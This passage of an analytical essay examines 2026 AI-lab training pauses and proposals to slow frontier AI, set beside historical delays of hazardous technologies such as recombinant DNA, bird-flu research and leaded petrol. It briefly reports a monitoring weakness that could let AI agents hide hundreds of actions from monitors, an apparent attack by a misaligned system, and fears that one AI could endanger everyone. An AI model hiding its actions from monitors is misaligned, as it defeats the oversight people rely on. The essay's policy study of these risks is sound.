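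In terms of Grace's inequality, Anthropic had decided to hold back only when its own restraint was likely to change the outcome. This is reasonable for a company that expects its rivals to carry on, but the condition may seldom hold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has found that the lead changed hands about every seven weeks. A company that loses first place that often rarely has a significant lead. If every leading company adopted the same rule, none of them would have to pause in a close race, however dangerous the models became. (Anthropic's summer pause doesn't contradict the new policy, because it stopped only part of its work.)

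Each dated pause was shorter than those seven weeks. OpenAI's September pause lasted 22% as long, its two-week pause 29%, and the 27 days before Astra's release 55%. The companies may have judged that they could tolerate pauses of this length, or the repairs may have taken that long.

A company that loses the lead for a few weeks can regain it, whereas in Tan's model the race ends when the first company deploys AGI. According to thezvi, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 were about level on Epoch's index of AI capabilities by late November, although Anthropic had previously been behind. Anthropic had paused too, so OpenAI's pauses don't clearly explain the change, and thezvi suggests that Anthropic may have gained ground partly by catching up on resources.

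### An extra year or two

In September Dario Amodei asked for something much longer, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned system might do. He warned that more capable systems could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to 12 months.

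Amodei thought that even "an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Whether he is right depends on how fast safety research reduces the risk. If it halves the risk every 1.4 years, one extra year removes 39% of it and two remove 63%, but if halving takes seven years, the same delays remove only 9% and 18%. Amodei is optimistic because he thinks current models can teach researchers a lot about what goes wrong. He is closer to Gan than to Bostrom on whether early lessons carry over to later systems.

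A year is also more than seven times the average lead, so no company could expect to take a year alone and stay ahead. Amodei's plan accounts for this in three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law required it. Finally, their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He also wanted tighter restrictions on advanced chips for China, so that a slowdown would not let it overtake the United States. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which does not directly slow progress.

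Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Demis Hassabis expressed support too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Musk's approach resembles Bostrom's advice to build quickly and release slowly, and neither would have done much about that summer's incidents, which all happened during testing.

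Trump and the Chinese government both rejected the idea, and critics disagreed about Amodei's motives. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto mentions the views that the essay was a marketing ploy before Anthropic's share sale and that pacing is nowhere near enough, but chooses to take Amodei's worries at face value. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that the companies calling for slower progress were still investing heavily in more capable systems. That is awkward for them, but also to be expected if their leaders want everyone to slow down and won't do it alone.

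In November Amodei followed up with proposals for legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says the risk of disaster depends on how carefully people build AI systems, and rejects the view that AI development is a roll of the dice with fixed odds. His argument for pacing depends on this belief, because in the waiting-time formula delay achieves nothing if the risk is fixed.

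In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Thezvi accepts that good safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems but doubts they will be enough for superintelligence. He also objects that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence while trying to set an example of responsible development, which encourages its rivals to copy both. If he is right, a company's good example could make each release safer but also make the most dangerous one happen sooner.

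Outside evaluators could at least tell each company whether the others had really stopped, which was nearly impossible to know in 2026. OpenAI announced on 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, that it had restarted its training on 1 October. A competitor that had stopped in response and relied on OpenAI's announcements would have stayed stopped for 22 days after OpenAI restarted. This can't happen in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms that stop never restart.

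Evaluators may find it harder to judge when a pause should end. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot earlier that year and found several weaknesses. One of them could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every flaw that affected the safeguards on its released products. According to The Straits Times, the groups had not verified the patches when they published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed.

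## Delays in other technologies whose dangers were known

OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses in 2026 mostly lasted weeks. European governments kept new genetically modified crops off the market for more than five years, while oil companies sold leaded petrol for decades after doctors warned against it. Most of these older cases are finished, so it is easier to see how long people waited and what ended the wait.

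### Gene splicing: seven months, then containment

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA. Many of them were biochemists, who had less experience with dangerous microbes than microbiologists did, according to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues to stop two kinds of experiment. According to *Trust in Science*, one kind created self-copying DNA that carried genes for bacterial toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other combined self-copying DNA with DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer.

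Seven months later, scientists met at Asilomar in California and lifted part of the moratorium, but still ruled out the most dangerous work. They agreed that laboratories should match their containment to the estimated risk, and that riskier experiments should use more secure rooms or weakened bacteria that could not survive outside. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines that the laboratories it funded had to follow. Most researchers therefore waited seven months, and some waited about two years or longer.

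Nobody had shown by then that the experiments were safe, but the scientists had agreed on how to contain them. The AI companies similarly resumed training after repairing their test environments. Reassuring evidence came later, from years of contained experiments, and NIH began to relax its rules in the late 1970s.

Some researchers resented the precautions even before the moratorium. At an earlier Asilomar meeting in 1973, Francis Black of Yale argued that safety measures would reduce the number of grants and slow down cancer research, so scientists should accept some risk (*Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). Like Bostrom, he was counting the deaths that a late cure might cause. But few companies had money at stake yet. Genentech, one of the first companies built on the technique, started in 1976.

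### Bird flu: one danger, three stops

In late 2011 the US government's biosecurity advisers reviewed two unpublished papers describing how scientists had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus to spread through the air between ferrets. The unaltered virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread between humans. In January 2012, 39 researchers agreed to stop such work for 60 days. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, reports that they extended the pause by almost eight months and formally ended it after a year.

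The researchers who paused their work wanted to give governments time to work out rules, and sixty days was probably never enough. When three leading researchers called for work to resume, they said some countries had met the conditions and others were close. NIH discussed draft funding rules with researchers in December 2012 and issued them in February 2013, just after the pause ended.

The pause did more to delay further experiments than to keep the existing results from being published. In March 2012, two months into the pause, the advisers dropped their objection to publishing the papers in full, voting unanimously for one and 12 to 6 for the other.

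In October 2014 the US government stopped funding research that might make influenza and two other kinds of virus more infectious or deadly. Federal laboratories had just reported shipping live anthrax bacteria that should have been dead, finding forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminating a milder flu virus with H5N1. None of these accidents involved viruses that scientists had made more dangerous, but they showed that even the best-equipped laboratories made mistakes.

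The funding pause lasted 38 months, until the health department adopted a review procedure in December 2017. Only four proposals went through this procedure in the next seven years, which Epstein finds surprising. In one survey, 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said their institutions did research that might produce such pathogens. Either many of the 63 misunderstood the definition or most of the research escaped review.

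By June 2025 NIH was again ending or suspending funding under a presidential order, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued that July, bars federal agencies from funding dangerous "gain-of-function" research, which gives a pathogen more harmful properties. Simon Wain-Hobson, who writes for a group that campaigns against such work, believes the ban covers the original bird flu experiments (*New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*).

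The three stops differed in scope and together covered about five of the fourteen and a half years from January 2012 to July 2026. The latest has no end date and doesn't bind privately funded laboratories. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the broad ban will make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

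### Crops that had to wait and aircraft that flew

The European Union approved no new genetically modified crops between October 1998 and May 2004. The halt was informal. Companies needed permission to sell a new crop, and in 1999 five governments, including those of France and Italy, said they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing such food. The EU adopted those rules in 2003, the same year the United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the halt at the World Trade Organization. Approvals then resumed, mostly for imports. European farmers still grow very few modified crops, so the delay has lasted much longer for them.

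Genetically modified crops fit the definition of a known hazard only loosely. Many consumers and governments thought they might be dangerous, but scientific reviews have generally found approved modified crops no riskier than conventional ones. A long delay is therefore poor evidence that a technology was dangerous.

American regulators let the Boeing 737 MAX keep flying while they waited for a fix to a known danger. In October 2018 one crashed in Indonesia after its flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told airlines how pilots should respond, and Boeing began working on a software fix. In December, with the aircraft still in service, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime of roughly 45 years. That is an average of one every three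 years, or about a one-in-ten chance of a crash in any four months.

A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, a little over four months after the first. The two crashes killed 346 people. After the first crash, pilots were given instructions for dealing with the flaw and work began on a fix, but the aircraft kept flying. Within days of the second, China and many other countries grounded it, and the FAA followed. The FAA lifted its order 20 months later, in November 2020, after Boeing had changed the software and the FAA had required new pilot training.

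### Leaded petrol

Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in 1923 because it stopped engines from knocking. Public health experts had already warned that exhaust fumes would poison people. In October 1924 five workers died after exposure to the additive at a refinery in New Jersey, and others suffered hallucinations. The Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, voluntarily withdrew it in May 1925. A government committee reported in January 1926 that it had found no good grounds for a ban, though it wanted more research. Sales resumed that year.

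The withdrawal was as long as the bird flu researchers' pause, but it had almost no lasting effect. Ethyl could improve safety for its own workers and go on selling. The harm to everyone else was spread thinly over millions of people and took decades to measure. American carmakers moved to unleaded fuel in the mid-1970s partly because lead ruins catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021.

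### Edited embryos and mirror bacteria

A person who grows from an edited embryo can pass the changes in their DNA on to later generations. Scientists began calling for limits on such editing in 2015, after the gene-editing tool CRISPR made it much easier. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui revealed that two girls had been born from embryos he had edited, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison. *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026) reports that the law in 70 countries treats editing embryos in this way as too dangerous.

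He Jiankui's experiment showed that a determined researcher could already produce an edited baby, though not safely. So for about eight years, clinics have held back from something technically possible. If they are waiting for embryo editing to become safe, the wait may be getting shorter. Two research teams reported in 2026 that a newer method, base editing, can change a single letter of an embryo's DNA with less risk of damaging whole chromosomes. But in some embryos the edit did not reach every cell, and both teams also found unintended changes.

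As embryo editing improves, more people may want to use it. At least three start-ups were considering it in 2025, according to Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*. One closed in March 2026, but its co-founder blamed a dispute between the founders and has since started another company with similar aims.

Mirror bacteria don't exist yet. Their molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life, so immune systems might fail to fight them and natural predators might not recognise them. In December 2024 a group of scientists, several of whom had once hoped to create mirror organisms, published a 299-page report on the danger. The report's conclusions are mostly extrapolations, because nobody can confirm how mirror bacteria would spread without making them (The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*).

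Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, dates the earliest warning about mirror life to 1992, well before the 2024 report's, and notes that the EU, the United States and China funded mirror-life projects, some as recently as 2019. No research group is now known to be trying to build a mirror organism. In July 2026 the United States banned federal funding for creating mirror organisms. A UNESCO ethics committee wants a global moratorium, but no binding rule applies worldwide. Experts think mirror life is 10 to 30 years away, so nobody can yet say how long the warnings will delay it, or whether it will ever arrive.

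### Technologies that people declined to use

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* discusses three further cases. One is geoengineering, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. AI Impacts estimates that it could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for a thousandth of the cost. Another is nuclear power, which some countries banned and others made very expensive. The third is human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. These might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month.

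In two of these cases, delay helped cause further delay. Geoengineering can't be shown to be safe without experiments, but opponents object to experiments because it hasn't been shown to be safe. Countries that built fewer nuclear plants also learned less about building them cheaply and safely. In the waiting-time formula, this corresponds to a safety learning rate near zero, at which a cautious decision-maker never deploys. AI companies would face the same problem if they stopped the research that could make their systems safe.

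A taboo can also weaken quickly. Few scientists studied geoengineering until the editor of a major climate journal took up the subject in 2006. Within two years the number of papers on it had risen more than twentyfold, though researchers still did very few outdoor experiments.

### The delays compared

| Case | Who recognised the danger | Length of delay | Voluntary or binding | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
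| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Researchers | 7 months for most work, about 2 years or more for some | Voluntary, then conditions on US funding | Containment rules |
| H5N1 research, 2012 | Government advisers and researchers | 1 year, announced as 60 days | Voluntary | Progress on government rules |
| US virus research funding, 2014 | US government | 38 months | Binding on federal funding | A review procedure |
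| Modified crops in the EU, 1998 | Consumers and some governments | 5 years 7 months | Binding | Labelling rules and trade pressure |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 | Boeing and regulators | None after the first crash, 20 months after the second | Binding | New software and training |
| Leaded petrol, 1920s | Public health experts | About 1 year, then decades of sales | Voluntary | A committee found no grounds for a ban |
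| Edited babies | Scientists and governments | About 8 years since the first births | Binding in many countries | Continuing |
| Mirror bacteria | Scientists | Not yet measurable | Mostly voluntary, with a US funding ban | Continuing |

Except for the pause on the riskiest recombinant DNA work, none of the completed voluntary pauses lasted much more than a year. The binding pauses lasted from 20 months to more than five years. Binding rules may cause longer delays, but governments may also be more willing to impose them when many people already want a long delay.

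### What the long delays have in common

It is easier for a few people to agree to stop than for thousands, but this helps only if the few want to stop. The bird flu pause needed only 39 researchers. Asilomar was also small, and *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* records that Western European governments set aside about $6,000 to send participants. One company, Ethyl, controlled almost the entire American supply of the additive in leaded petrol and could have ended sales without consulting competitors, but it wanted to continue.

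Rules also seem likely to last longer when people can see who breaks them. Nobody can secretly run an airline or build an ordinary nuclear power station. Embryo editing is much easier to hide, and He Jiankui's work became widely known only when he announced it. Yet few people seem to have followed him, perhaps because doctors risk prison and their careers if a child's DNA later reveals the editing. Stronger rules have failed elsewhere because violations could be hidden. A treaty banning biological weapons took effect in March 1975, a month after Asilomar (Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*), but the Soviet Union kept developing them in secret.

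Waiting for a risky technology is easier when there is a cheap substitute. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos tested instead of edited, and European farmers could keep planting conventional seed instead of genetically modified seed. Mirror-image molecules may provide useful drugs without anyone creating a mirror organism. But a substitute that suits customers may do little for the seller. Leaded petrol had a substitute from the start, and General Motors' researchers knew that alcohol also prevented engine knocking, but the company could earn more from the lead additive because it could control it through patents.

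Two cases do not fit the expectation that a seller will wait longer if it will suffer from the harm. Boeing kept the 737 MAX in service after the first crash while it worked on the fix, although its executives surely knew that a second crash would be ruinous. The crashes cost the company about $20 billion. Modified crops had the longest completed delay in the table, even though any damage would have fallen mainly on consumers and the countryside, not on the seed companies.

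The advantage of being first is harder to judge. Nobody stands to make a fortune from creating the first mirror bacterium, which must make the work easier to give up. Scientists do compete to publish first, but the two leading bird flu teams had written up their main results before they agreed to pause. Boeing was losing orders to Airbus throughout the grounding, but it had to wait because the decision was the FAA's.

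These exceptions suggest that it matters more who has to give permission. Companies needed approval before selling a modified crop in Europe, so governments could delay it by doing nothing. Oil companies didn't need approval for leaded petrol, and opponents had to prove that it was harmful. AI Impacts adds that regulators get the blame if they approve something dangerous but little credit if they approve something useful, which gives them a reason to say no. But requiring permission isn't sufficient to cause a delay, since France also required it for nuclear power stations and built dozens of them.

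### How far AI matches

Only a few companies can build the most advanced AI, which ought to make an agreement easier, but in other respects they are much less like the 39 bird flu researchers. They compete for customers, some of them are in China, and a company that gets ahead may expect to gain far more than scientific credit. AI Impacts expects companies to capture the value of AI more easily than that of nuclear power or geoengineering. Its main doubt about its own cases is that perhaps nobody was strongly tempted to pursue those technologies, because the benefits would have gone to society at large.

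Violations would also be harder to detect, because a data centre training a dangerous model may look the same from outside as one updating a search engine. Customers can keep using the current model, a fairly good substitute, while they wait for the next. A short delay therefore harms them less, but that doesn't reassure a company that fears losing them to a rival.

AI companies would have to pay for small disasters, as Boeing did, but not for a disaster that killed everyone who could sue them. Restraint with past technologies also did not have to be complete to be useful. If one country had built a nuclear power station that others considered unsafe, it would have added roughly the risk of one station. AI Impacts warns that a single powerful AI system might endanger everyone, in which case rules as effective as those for nuclear power would still be inadequate.

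Scientists have warned against both mirror bacteria and advanced AI before anyone has built either, but timing makes the comparison less encouraging than it first appears. The mirror-life researchers gave up a distant goal that few people had invested in. Thousands of people have already built careers on AI, and half of Americans use it for research. To forgo advanced AI, companies would have to give up the next version of a product they already sell, a position much like that of the oil companies by the late 1920s.

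### Why famous cases mislead

People remember Asilomar because the scientists paused some of their experiments. If they had carried on despite Berg's letter and nothing had gone wrong, historians would probably have written much less about it. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* by design collects cases in which somebody gave up a valuable technology because of harm to others. That is a sensible way to learn how restraint works, but it can't show how often restraint happens.

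Studying only famous cases could greatly exaggerate how often a known hazard leads to a long delay. Suppose people recognised a serious hazard in 1,000 technologies and delayed 50 of them for a long time. If 80% of the long delays became famous but only 2% of the other cases did, there would be 40 famous cases with a long delay and 19 without. Long delays would make up about two-thirds of the famous cases, but only one in twenty of all cases.

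Fame also distorts the picture in the opposite direction, by making delays look rarer than they were. Leaded petrol is notorious because companies sold it for so long and it did so much damage. People may forget a dangerous product that its inventor quietly abandoned, as they may forget unreleased AI models. It is hard to say which bias is larger.

Eight cases are also too few to separate the effects of the conditions. Six conditions that can each be present or absent make 64 combinations, and two of the eight cases concern much the same virus research. Anyone who looks for patterns after reading the histories can find several that fit, and this objection also applies to the conditions above. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists only three investigated cases and more than a dozen that are only plausible, including modified crops and human genetic engineering.

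Researchers could build a fairer sample by starting with the warnings. For example, they could take every serious technological hazard that a national academy of sciences raised between 1950 and 2000 and find out what happened to each technology, including the obscure ones.
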